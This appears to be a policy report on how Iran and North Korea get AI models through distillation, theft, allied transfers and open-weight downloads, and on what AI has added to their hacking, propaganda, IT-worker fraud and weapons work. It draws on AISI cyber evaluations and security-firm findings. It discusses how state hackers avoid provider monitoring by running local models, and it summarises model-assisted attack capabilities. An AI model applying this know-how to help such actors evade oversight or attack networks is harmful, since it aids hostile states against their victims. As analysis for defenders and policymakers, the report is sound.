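Chinese laboratories have other advantages. They already have strong models, so they can use the copied answers to improve a model that is nearly as good as the one they copied. They have large computing clusters and experienced teams that can tell which answers help. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi also have many users, and fed those users' conversations into Claude to get better answers to train on. An Iranian laboratory could write prompts or buy transcripts, as SenseTime did, but would find it harder to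 get such a wide range of realistic tasks.

Computing power would be less of a problem for Iran than keeping thousands of accounts active and building reliable tests of whether the student model was improving. Training V4-Flash on as many exchanges as Alibaba collected, at 2,000 tokens each, would take about 20,000 chip-hours, or little more than a week on a hundred chips. An AI model could also do part of the work. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor the training runs.

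If Iran used distillation, it would most likely train a downloaded model such as V4-Flash or one of the open Qwen models, so it would still depend on open release. Iran and North Korea also have little reason to copy Claude themselves, because Chinese companies have already copied some of its abilities and publish many of their models. A state that downloads one of these models benefits from that copying without needing Claude accounts.

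A small campaign would make more sense for a specific purpose. Iran might want a model that writes better Persian, for example, or knows a particular programming tool. A few thousand good answers could make a downloaded model better at such a task, but would not bring it close to Claude overall.

### Finished products from Russia and China

Allies have so far helped mostly with equipment and services, and relatively little with large AI models. Russia now builds its own version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone. Ukrainian officials reported that one Russian-made Shahed contained an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer used to run AI in robots and drones. With a camera, the module could help the drone recognise a target even when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

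Russia could pass such improvements back to Iran, but there is no public evidence that Iran used this variant in the 2026 war. Iran would not need Russia to get the module, because the cheapest Jetson computers cost a few hundred dollars and Iranian buyers have long obtained Western electronics through middlemen. Russia's experience of making the system work in combat would be harder to get. A Jetson in a drone runs a small image-recognition program, which has little to do with the language models at the centre of the dispute over open release.

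Chinese companies can provide analysis that Iran would otherwise have to do itself. In early 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite pictures of American forces in the Middle East, with aircraft and other equipment marked by software. The US State Department had earlier accused another company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of using satellite images to support Houthi attacks on American interests. Chang Guang denied the accusation. Someone who receives images with the targets already marked doesn't need their own satellite or AI model, and needs far fewer analysts. An open language model could not replace this service because it has no recent pictures.

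Iran has bought surveillance technology in the same way. Tiandy, a Chinese manufacturer of cameras and face recognition systems, has sold equipment to Iranian security forces. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Tiandy, partly because the company had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American products. Buyers of such systems get cameras, software and technical support that work together.

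Chinese AI services that Iranians or North Koreans use over the internet are less private than they may seem. DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, including some from a person working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. Claude's American developer could then read these requests, which contained working login details for a Russian government database. A security service that learned of this case would have a good reason to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

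### What Russia could give North Korea

North Korea has sought Russia's cooperation on AI. In the treaty that Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin signed in June 2024, the two countries agreed to encourage joint research in fields including AI. Russia is also indebted to North Korea for the soldiers and ammunition it has sent for the war against Ukraine.

Russia is an unlikely source of a leading language model, however. Western export controls limit its own supply of advanced chips, and its developers also use Chinese open models. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, said in 2025 that it had used the weights of a Qwen model as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. North Korea could download the Qwen weights directly.

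Russia has more to offer in military AI, because it has years of drone footage from Ukraine and engineers who have adapted their systems to jamming. The footage could help North Korea train programs that recognise vehicles or trenches, which are small enough programs for old graphics cards. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. The reports did not show whether Russia had helped or how well the AI worked.

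China could do much more for North Korea. It has excellent models, its own AI chips and universities that already write papers with North Korean scientists. But North Korean companies reportedly smuggle graphics cards past Chinese customs, which suggests that Beijing does not supply such chips openly, although officials may tolerate some of the trade. A Chinese company could also rent computing power to North Korea, which would be easier to hide than a shipment of servers. China would keep control of the machines, though, and could end the arrangement at any time.

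### Which route could replace a download

A successful theft would give a state a better model than any open one, but no government could count on succeeding. The attempt might take months or years and might fail at the last step. Open models have been less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the state would have to steal a newer model about every year to keep its advantage. North Korea's hackers would also have less time to steal cryptocurrency, and the country would need servers it is not known to have.

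Distillation could give results within weeks, and for a narrow task it might cost only thousands of dollars. Even if developers stopped publishing new models, a state that already had V4-Flash could keep it useful by training it on the answers of newer closed models. V4-Flash would improve at the chosen tasks, but its size and original training would limit how much.

China could privately give Iran or North Korea a model's weights, which would fully replace a download and be the quickest route. The weights of V4-Pro fit on a single hard disk, so an official could hand them over in an afternoon at almost no cost. Neither country would need to hack anyone, and both could keep the model even if relations with China worsened. But Beijing would have to decide to give the model to a particular government and accept the diplomatic risk if the transfer became public. Beijing does not have to make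 that decision when a Chinese company publishes the same weights for everyone.

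## Downloading an open model and putting it to work

How much Iran and North Korea gain from an open model depends on how capable it is and what their own people manage to do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how good open models are at hacking. The best evidence of how a sanctioned state uses them comes from servers that North Korean hackers were using.

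### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's earlier tests, open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

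Open models did worse at long attacks. AISI tests these on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where the attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

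The "four to seven months" quoted in news reports therefore combines a result of four or five months on short tasks with one of nearly seven months on long attacks. AISI puts less weight on the long-attack result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Skilled hackers can make up for a model losing track by managing the plan themselves and giving it one step at a time, so the short-task result is probably the better guide for North Korea's best groups.

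Open models have since improved a good deal. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first closed model to do so, but it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

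Kimi K3 was further behind the best closed models on a test of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is an attack that can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

By December, an open model had caught up with the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three newer and better-protected networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close to succeeding. Ten attempts are too few to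 say which model is better, because one that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate from about 11% to 60%.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish the weights until November, so the lag was four months for a paying customer and five for a state that wanted its own copy. The US export order of June, which covered Mythos 5, therefore kept this level of hacking ability from foreign users for about five months, at least as far as these tests can measure.

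All of this is about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. Nobody seems to have measured it for the work Iran's security units were doing with Claude, such as building surveillance software or writing propaganda in six languages.

### What the models cost and what they refuse

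Open models are also cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a group with $10,000 could pay for about 36,000 such tasks with V4-Pro or 800 with Opus 4.5. The difference was smaller in the other pair, where GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get very far.

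These are the prices developers advertise for using the models over the internet. A state that pays DeepSeek $0.28 sends its requests to DeepSeek and gives up the privacy of a local model. If it runs V4-Pro itself, it pays for chips and electricity instead, and the cost per task depends mostly on how busy it keeps the machines.

Price is unlikely to determine whether North Korea uses open or closed models, since it steals billions of dollars. Hackers with free accounts or stolen API keys don't pay for closed models anyway. Low prices matter more for tasks that need huge numbers of attempts. The North Korean group APT45, for example, sent thousands of prompts about known software flaws. Someone using a closed service on that scale would also be more likely to attract the provider's attention.

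Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Hackers may not need to, because K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

The July comparison with Kimi K3 may understate how much open models help a hostile state, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. A North Korean using a false account gets the version with safeguards. If the closed model refuses a job, an open model from the same month may be the best tool the state can get, even though it scores lower in tests.

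### When an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a weak path for the model to find, as they had in The Last Ones.

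GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 also failed, so no open model had reached this level by early December.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model will match it at some point between these dates:

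mid-November 2026 + 4 months = mid-March 2027

mid-November 2026 + 7 months = mid-June 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar but less exact forecast. Martin quotes its assessment that open models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

The calculation assumes that open models will stay the same distance behind closed ones, but closed models have not improved at a steady pace. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

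The same lag in months can therefore correspond to very different gaps in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 8 months, a closed model 7 months ahead can handle tasks 2^(7/8) ≈ 1.8 times as long as the open model. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model can handle tasks 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8 times as long.

AISI warned in July that its measurements could not predict whether open models would make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 roughly on schedule, which makes the extrapolation more credible. But this is only one case, and open models might take longer to match a bigger jump. Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best models.

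Even an open model that solved Zero Energy might fail against a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company's security team could notice an intruder and lock them out at any time during a 15-hour attack.

Iran and North Korea would also need computers powerful enough to run the model. A group limited to the graphics cards North Korea is known to have must use much smaller models, which are further behind. For most hackers in Pyongyang, the real lag could be well over seven months.

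### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

The South Korean security company Genians spent months tracking the servers that the North Korean group Kimsuky used to control hacked computers. Kimsuky works for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. Genians found that the group also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI.

Part of the evidence for North Korean authorship is that someone typed Korean words with North Korean spellings, and kept those spellings even after deleting and retyping the text. Their computer's manufacturer was also listed as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. Either clue would be easy to fake, but the attacks also shared methods with earlier ones that Genians had attributed to Kimsuky.

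Genians found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three free programs for running language models on one's own computer. It also found a database for searching documents, speech recognition software, parts for building AI agents and a collection of study material.

| Find | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, with the key files it creates when it first starts | Someone installed and started it | Which model they ran, if any, and how often |
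| GPT4All, with a database for searching the user's own documents | Someone installed it and, according to Genians, set up the document search | Which documents it searched |
| Msty, including the part that runs local models | Someone installed it | Whether they used it with a local model or a closed one, since it works with both |
| Two versions of the speech recognition model Whisper, with a guide in Korean | The group had the software and was learning to use it | Whether it transcribed any stolen recordings |
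| Code packages for running models, building agents and connecting to OpenAI's services | The group was preparing to build AI into its own programs | Whether it finished any such program |
| Web pages in Korean that explain machine learning to beginners | At least one person was new to the subject | How many others were, and how far they got |

The document database could be the most useful of these to a spy. A program like GPT4All searches a folder of documents for passages related to a question, then gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer. Spies who had stolen thousands of emails could ask in plain Korean who is meeting whom, without reading them all. Genians treats the database as direct evidence that the group tried to connect its own documents to a model, but does not identify any of the documents. The group may have been testing the feature on harmless files.

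Genians also thinks the three programs show that the group was systematically comparing ways to run a model. That may be right, but a beginner who installed whatever each new guide recommended would leave the same traces.

Whisper is the only model that Genians names. OpenAI published its weights in 2022, so the one open model that researchers can definitely say Kimsuky has is American. The largest version has about 1.5 billion weights and needs roughly 3 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, so it would fit easily on the gaming card that appears in North Korean research papers. If Kimsuky transcribed stolen phone calls with it, no outside company would have received the recordings.

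Genians found no sign that the group had trained or fine-tuned a model. The logs showed neither the large collections of text that training requires nor the files it would have produced. This is fairly strong evidence that the people using these servers did neither, but much weaker evidence about North Korea as a whole, because a server used to control hacked computers is an unlikely place to train a model.

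### The same users kept using ChatGPT

These hackers also used closed models, even though they had local ones. The logs show that one hacker typed a question in Korean about a setting in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the translation into ChatGPT. The hacker may have found that ChatGPT gave better answers in English.

They also used Cursor, an AI coding program that normally sends its requests to models on other companies' machines. In one case they used it to edit a document that they then checked as a PDF. Some of the code packages were for connecting to OpenAI's services, so the group seems to have planned to keep using closed models in its own software.

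In another, much more revealing request, the user asked for something to be checked carefully for cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail passwords and other personal information. The log does not show which AI received the request, or whether any did. A local model would have been the obvious choice, but the user had already sent the text to an American company by putting it through Google Translate.

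### Decoys with the blanks left in

Kimsuky sends its victims decoys, ordinary-looking documents that they see while malware installs itself. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* examined 29 decoy files that the group used in August 2026. Only 11 were distinct, and the other 18 were copies under different names. The decoys included insurance bills, notices of interest payments and instructions for shop managers.

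Four of the 11 documents listed "opencode" as the program that created them. Opencode is a free AI agent that writes code and produces files from instructions in ordinary language. All four had the same creation time to the second, so the group probably used a script to create them in one batch.

Nobody seems to have read the documents before sending them out. They still contained the AI's notes marking details it did not know, for a person to fill in later. One document offered companies loans at 2.0% interest, with a note that the figure was a placeholder. Genians counted as many as nine such notes, which a careful victim might have noticed.

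Four other documents came from an automated browser with no visible window. They looked more professional and had no placeholders. Genians thinks an AI model wrote them too, since the wording was nearly the same and only the topic changed. This evidence is less convincing than the opencode label, because an ordinary template would give the same result.

These files are good evidence that Kimsuky used an AI agent in real attacks, but not that it used a local model. Opencode is open-source, but it can work with either a closed model over the internet or a model on the user's own computer, and the files include only the agent's name, not the model's.

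### The skill that a download still requires

Open release spared Kimsuky the hardest part of the work, which is training a model, and free programs spared it much of the engineering. Ollama and Msty are about as easy to install as office software, so a hacker who knows nothing about machine learning can set up a private chatbot in an afternoon. Either program can run a small model on an ordinary computer without a special graphics card.

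The remaining work was still hard enough that the group had to learn how to do it. To make a model sort stolen files automatically, someone has to choose a model, connect it to the group's own software, test it and deal with its mistakes. Kimsuky had collected the parts for this and was reading about how to use them. In the terms used earlier, it had operational talent, was acquiring engineering talent and showed no sign of research talent.

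The installed programs are weaker evidence of engineering skill than the first news reports suggested, because free software has made it easy to run models offline. A fine-tuned model or a finished agent would have been better evidence, but Genians found neither. The installed programs also don't prove that the group has good hardware.

It is also odd that the group relied on beginners' guides from the web. North Korea has AI institutes and university departments, so a state hacking group might be expected to have a specialist to ask. The country's AI researchers and its hackers may have little to do with each other. Or the study material may have belonged to one or two newcomers, and the group's best programmers may work elsewhere.

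A shortage of engineers therefore limits what a state gets from open models, but less than it once did, because AI can help teach people how to use it. A hacker can ask ChatGPT or a local model how to connect a model to a program, and get an answer that fits their code better than a general guide would.

### Whether a local model is the safer choice

Genians argues that local models are particularly attractive to state hackers because their conversations never reach an outside AI company. This is an advantage because Anthropic discovered the missile cell in Yemen and the Iranian security units by reading their requests.

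But outsiders still learned a great deal about Kimsuky's use of AI from the group's own servers. The logs contained keystrokes and copied text, probably because the group had been testing its spying tools on its own computers. Running a model locally removes the AI company's oversight but doesn't stop someone who breaks into the machine. It may even make a break-in worse for the group, because the documents, questions and answers can all be in the same place.

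A group that rents its servers also has to worry about the company that owns them. The two spreadsheets among Kimsuky's decoys listed "AzureUser" as their author, a common default name on machines rented from Microsoft. Genians took this as a sign that the group may have made them on such a machine. If the group ran a model there, no AI company would see the requests, but Microsoft could still switch off the machine, or give investigators a copy of its disk if a court ordered it to.

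Even so, use of a local model is usually harder to monitor. Genians needed months of work and some carelessness by the hackers to see part of what one group was doing. The advantage is greatest for a unit that never connects its machine to the internet, as a weapons laboratory might. Hackers benefit less because they have to be online to do their work.

Kimsuky may have meant to keep secret material on its local models and use ChatGPT for the rest. The logs are too incomplete to show whether it did so consistently, but the request that went through Google Translate suggests it did not.

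### Nothing as direct for Iran

A search of public reports found no security company that has published comparable evidence of local models from an Iranian state hacking group's servers. The closest case is Iran's national AI platform, which very likely runs downloaded models, but it is for companies and the public, so it isn't evidence of what the intelligence services use.

Iranian hackers could certainly do what Kimsuky did. The programs are free, the same models are available to them, and Iran probably has more people with the right training than North Korea. The security units that Anthropic banned in 2026 also have a good reason to switch to local models, since they now know the company could read their work.

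The lack of a known case is weak evidence that they have not switched. Researchers know about Kimsuky's local models only because Genians was already tracking the group's servers and Kimsuky had left detailed logs on them.

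## What AI has added to Iranian and North Korean operations

Open models cannot have made Iran or North Korea more capable than all AI together has, open and closed. If AI as a whole has done little for some task, open release has done little for it too, whichever model the state used:

best result with all AI − best result without open models ≤ best result with all AI − best result with no AI

This limit applies to capability but not to secrecy, because a group that uses no AI leaves no record of requests with a foreign company either. The limit also applies only to the past, and AI has improved a great deal since most of the evidence appeared.

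### Iran's crises of 2026

Iran had strong reasons to use whatever AI it had in 2026. The government crushed mass protests in January, and the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future studied the period from January to June in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). It concluded that AI very likely sped up what Iran could already do in hacking, propaganda, military operations and repression, and did not create new abilities.

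The company's analysts drew on reports by security and AI companies, social media, statements by Iran's government and armed forces, and investigations by activists. The quality of this evidence varies a lot by field. Propaganda is public by design, and hackers leave code behind, but much of what Iran's security forces did in early 2026 happened during an 88-day internet blackout.

### Faster hacking, with the same methods

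Iranian hackers used AI to research targets, write malware and compose convincing messages. The security company CloudSEK repeated research that the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers once did with ChatGPT, and its AI agent found one more exposed control system. CloudSEK said that with AI, an attacker who started with only an intention could have a list of reachable American industrial devices with known default passwords in under five minutes.

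CloudSEK measured what its own researchers could do, and such devices were not hard to find before. According to the *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) by TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, its researchers put imitation fuel-tank gauges online in 2015 and found that attackers were already looking for them. Many real gauges accept simple commands from anyone who can connect to them. In 2026, suspected Iranian hackers tampered with gauges across the United States, including those on 15 tanks belonging to one chain of shops. AI could have shortened their search, but the attack required little skill.

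Several Iranian groups left traces of AI in their malware. The security company Group-IB found emojis, which human programmers rarely use in status messages, in four of the status messages in a program by the espionage group MuddyWater. Check Point, another security company, found several signs of AI in a program that the group Nimbus Manticore used during the war. These traces are decent evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but they don't show how much it wrote, how much time it saved or which model it was.

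Investigators could identify the AI model used in one wartime attack. A group calling itself Ababil of Minab, which Recorded Future links to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that deleted databases. The group used the script to attack Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, on 11 April.

Hackers without AI can also rent malware instead of writing everything themselves. TrendAI examined data from a server that MuddyWater very probably ran and found a program rented from a Russian-speaking criminal platform alongside the group's own tools. AI that helps a group write more malware is less useful if the group can already rent good malware.

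### RedKitten and the limits of borrowed skill

The best test of whether AI can replace skill is a campaign that the French security company HarfangLab described in *RedKitten* (2026). It used five Excel files that supposedly listed 200 people who died in Tehran around the time of the January crackdown. The likely targets were activists and organisations trying to document the deaths.

When a victim opened a file and enabled its macros (small programs inside the document), the macro extracted source code from the file and used Windows' own tools to turn it into a working program. It then used a legitimate Windows program to load the spyware. The spyware read its settings from pictures of kittens and received commands through the messaging service Telegram.

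HarfangLab thought AI had very probably written at least part of the macro, because of its style and comments such as "PART 5". Parts of the work were clever, but it also had careless mistakes. The birth dates in the list did not match the ages, and the macro left a log on the victim's desktop. According to Recorded Future, HarfangLab concluded that AI could not make up for hasty assembly and a "lack of deep technical understanding".

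Even if that conclusion is right, AI may still have helped the developer a great deal, because nobody knows what the same developer could have built alone. A weak programmer who ends up with clumsy but working spyware may have gained more than an expert who saves an afternoon. However, HarfangLab saw the spyware running only on what appeared to be researchers' test machines, so there is no evidence that it ever infected a real target's device.

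The developer had also been working on the spyware since early October, well before the protests began. The decoy took much less time to make. It listed deaths up to 20 January, and the finished archive dates from 22 January.

HarfangLab attributed the campaign with medium confidence to a Persian speaker aligned with the Iranian state, but could not identify the group. Cases like this one give a biased picture of AI's value, because a skilled developer would delete the emojis and telltale comments, and researchers might then see good malware with no sign that AI helped write it.

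### Propaganda at the speed of the news

AI has made the clearest difference to Iran's propaganda. The group Explosive Media makes videos in which Lego figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu act out the war to rap music with an AI-generated voice. One of its representatives told the New Yorker that AI lets the group make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. A small studio would normally need weeks to make a conventional computer animation of that length, and by then it would be out of date.

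Explosive Media calls itself independent, but it told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. Outlets controlled by the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the Supreme Leader, reposted Explosive Media's videos almost immediately. Recorded Future thinks the videos are probably state-backed, even if the state did not produce them.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, counted nearly a billion views in 50 days for the accounts of Iranian diplomats, who were posting AI-made jokes about American leaders. The accounts also collected 22 million likes, and Recorded Future puts the response at 30 times the pre-war level. But interest in Iranian embassy posts would have jumped during a war with the United States even without AI. The view count also covers all of the accounts' posts, not just the AI-made ones.

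Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, has a narrower and therefore more useful count. It found 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families had over 40 million views, an average of about 850,000 per account. Cyabra thinks hundreds of these videos came from only two or three prompts, in which case a few people could have produced them all.

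Neither organisation measured whether anyone changed their mind. Iran's fakes led some people to dismiss genuine photographs of large pro-government rallies as AI-generated.

Iran's propaganda videos are the strongest case for a real gain from AI. Iran was already running fake accounts and exaggerating its victories, but making many convincing videos within a day of an event is close to a new ability. The videos are very weak evidence for a gain from open release, because they could have come from open or closed video generators, and Recorded Future does not say which kind Explosive Media used.

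### Missiles, drones and cameras

Before the war, Iranian commanders advertised AI in several weapons, including the Abu Mahdi cruise missile, the Fath-360 ballistic missile and the Almas anti-tank missile. When the Guards described their attacks during the war, they praised other things, such as massed salvos and the new Fattah-2 hypersonic glide vehicle. Recorded Future found no wreckage, wartime claim or foreign assessment confirming that the missiles used AI.

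The evidence on drones is similar. No public examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June identified AI components. An army spokesman said that the Arash-2 drone, which Iran had advertised as navigating with AI, hit Israel's Ben Gurion Airport on 21 March, but neither Israel nor the United States confirmed the strike or the use of AI. An Iranian drone boat did hit an oil tanker on 1 March, but remote control or a programmed route could explain how it reached the ship.

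Software can leave no visible trace in wreckage, and the Guards may have kept a working system secret. An Israeli strike on 26 March killed the admiral who had made most of the claims about AI missiles. But he had nearly a month of war in which to promote them, and Iran's media exaggerated almost everything else. The most likely explanation is that AI made little difference to the missiles. Nobody has confirmed that Iran used Russia's AI-equipped drones either.

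AI has probably mattered more for surveillance at home. According to leaked records published by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, an Iranian company acquired a license for FindFace, a Russian face recognition system, in 2019. The system can identify people on camera and map whom they meet. An Iranian security researcher thinks it was running during the January crackdown, though there is no direct proof. Iran bought FindFace as a finished product years before open language models became capable, so the release of those models did not contribute to it.

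### North Korea's job applicants

The best evidence that AI has changed a North Korean operation comes from the country's IT workers. 38 North's February 2026 paper, *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, describes how they adopted it in stages. At first they got past identity checks without deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. From the third quarter of 2025, they used deepfakes more often, along with software that altered their voices and removed background noise.

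The workers also use language models during interviews, copying the live subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a model and using the answers it returns. One worker did this in an interview, secured through a recruiter in Florida, with an organisation that specialised in AI. About 20 other companies showed interest in him the same day. This account comes from an unpublished March 2025 analysis, which outsiders cannot check. TrendAI's own email scanning supports the general picture, as it showed several North Korean applicants reaching online interviews.

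The number of job applications from North Koreans seems to have risen sharply. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the head of Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices, as saying that North Koreans sent one in every 343 job applications to his customers last year and one in 47 this year, a more than sevenfold increase. Pindrop profits from alarm about fake applicants, and it may have become better at spotting them or gained customers that attract more of them. One worker with a language model can also send many more applications than before, so the number of workers and the wages they earn may not have risen as much.

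For some of these workers, however, AI did more than speed things up. Anthropic found that they could not do basic technical work without Claude, so AI let them hold jobs that had been out of reach. For the government, which had been sending skilled people into such jobs for years, AI enlarged an existing scheme. Which description is more useful depends on whether the state was short of workers or short of jobs for them.

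### Thefts of cryptocurrency

North Korea was already stealing large sums without much known help from AI. NK Insider's *North Korea's new cybercriminals* (2026) cites a US Treasury estimate of at least $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025. More than half came from one attack on the exchange Bybit. A high annual total is weak evidence that AI has made the hackers better, because so much of it can come from a single theft.

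Two attacks in April 2026 brought in another $577 million, according to TrendAI. In one, hackers spent months winning the trust of people who could approve withdrawals at Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. They got withdrawals approved in advance, then took $285 million in about 12 minutes. Deception and a trick with the exchange's technology are enough to explain the theft without AI.

AI's role is unclear even when the deception takes place on video. The FBI says that a North Korean operation it calls FaceStealer stole more than $400 million through fake video calls. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the thefts to deepfakes, but The Jerusalem Post's *North Korean hackers use recorded images to steal millions in cryptocurrency* refers to recorded images. If the hackers mostly replayed old footage, AI may have contributed very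 little. The victims joined the calls through imitations of programs such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams, which can also be made without AI.

### The best-documented cases

These 12 cases include several that Anthropic, Google and Genians uncovered.

| User | Task | Model | Open or closed | Evidence of a real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT42 (Iran) | Researching targets and inventing people to approach them | Gemini | Closed | Google saw the requests, but the time saved is unknown |
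| Ababil of Minab (Iran) | Improving a script that deletes databases | ChatGPT | Closed | The group used the script in an attack, but might have managed alone |
| Two security units (Iran) | Building surveillance software | Claude | Closed | Strong: Claude did the work of an engineering department for one unit |
| MuddyWater (Iran) | Writing part of a malicious program | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: emojis in the code |
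| RedKitten (probably Iran) | Writing spyware | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: no known victims |
| Nimbus Manticore (Iran) | Writing a malicious program | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: patterns in the code |
| Explosive Media (works for Iran) | Making propaganda videos | Unknown | Unknown | Strong for speed, though the figure is the group's own |
| 47 fake accounts (pro-Iran) | Faking scenes of American casualties | Unknown | Unknown | Strong for volume, unknown for persuasion |
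| IT workers (North Korea) | Getting and doing remote jobs | Claude, ChatGPT | Closed | Strong: some seemed unable to do the work without AI |
| APT45 (North Korea) | Analysing flaws and testing attack code | Probably Gemini | Closed | Fairly strong: Google thought the volume impractical without AI |
| Kimsuky (North Korea) | Making decoy documents | Unknown, through the agent opencode | Unknown | Weak: the group used them with the blanks still in |
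| Kimsuky (North Korea) | Preparing to use local models | Whisper | Open | None: Genians could not show what the group did with it |

Five of the 12 cases involve closed models and one involves an open model. The model type in the other six is unknown, so the open share could be anywhere from 1 in 12 (8%) to 7 in 12 (58%). The true range is wider because published cases lean towards closed models.

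In each of the strong cases, AI did a large amount of fairly ordinary work, such as programming, answering interview questions or making videos, for people who lacked the staff or the skill. Good open models can do much of this too, and probably could have replaced the closed ones in several of these cases, with some loss of quality. But none of the 12 cases shows a state gaining an ability because a model was open.

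### Weapons design and intelligence analysis

Public evidence is thinnest for the uses that worry governments most. The missile cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, but no comparable case is publicly known in Iran's or North Korea's own weapons programmes. TrendAI describes tests of AI-guided missiles in North Korea in May 2026 as confirmed but does not explain what the AI did. Kim Jong Un had told a party congress in February that AI was an immediate priority and spoke of "various AI unmanned attack complexes". 38 North describes some of the country's military experiments as early-stage. It also discusses what AI could add to North Korea's surveillance of its own people but documents no such system in use.

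A state with experienced weapons scientists may gain less from AI than an amateur would, because it already has most of the knowledge a model can offer. Its delays come from elsewhere. Suppose a missile project takes 100 weeks, 20 for calculations and software and 80 for making parts, testing them and repairing what broke. If AI makes the first part five times as fast, the project takes

20 ÷ 5 + 80 = 84 weeks

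and the state saves 16%. Even an AI that did the calculations instantly could not save more than 20%. An amateur who could not do the calculations at all might go from having no design to having one, which is a much bigger change, though he would still need a workshop and a test range.

North Korea is well past that stage. In the first half of 2026 it reportedly tested a new solid-fuel engine for intercontinental missiles and unveiled another uranium enrichment site, and nobody has linked either to AI.

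This argument faces two good objections. The first is that experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they can get more out of the same model than an amateur can. The second is that a country can have excellent rocket engineers and still lack, say, people who can program a drone to recognise a tank. NK Insider reports that American intelligence agencies believe North Korea's hackers spy partly to fill such gaps. AI would help Iranian and North Korean scientists most in neighbouring fields where they are close to being amateurs.

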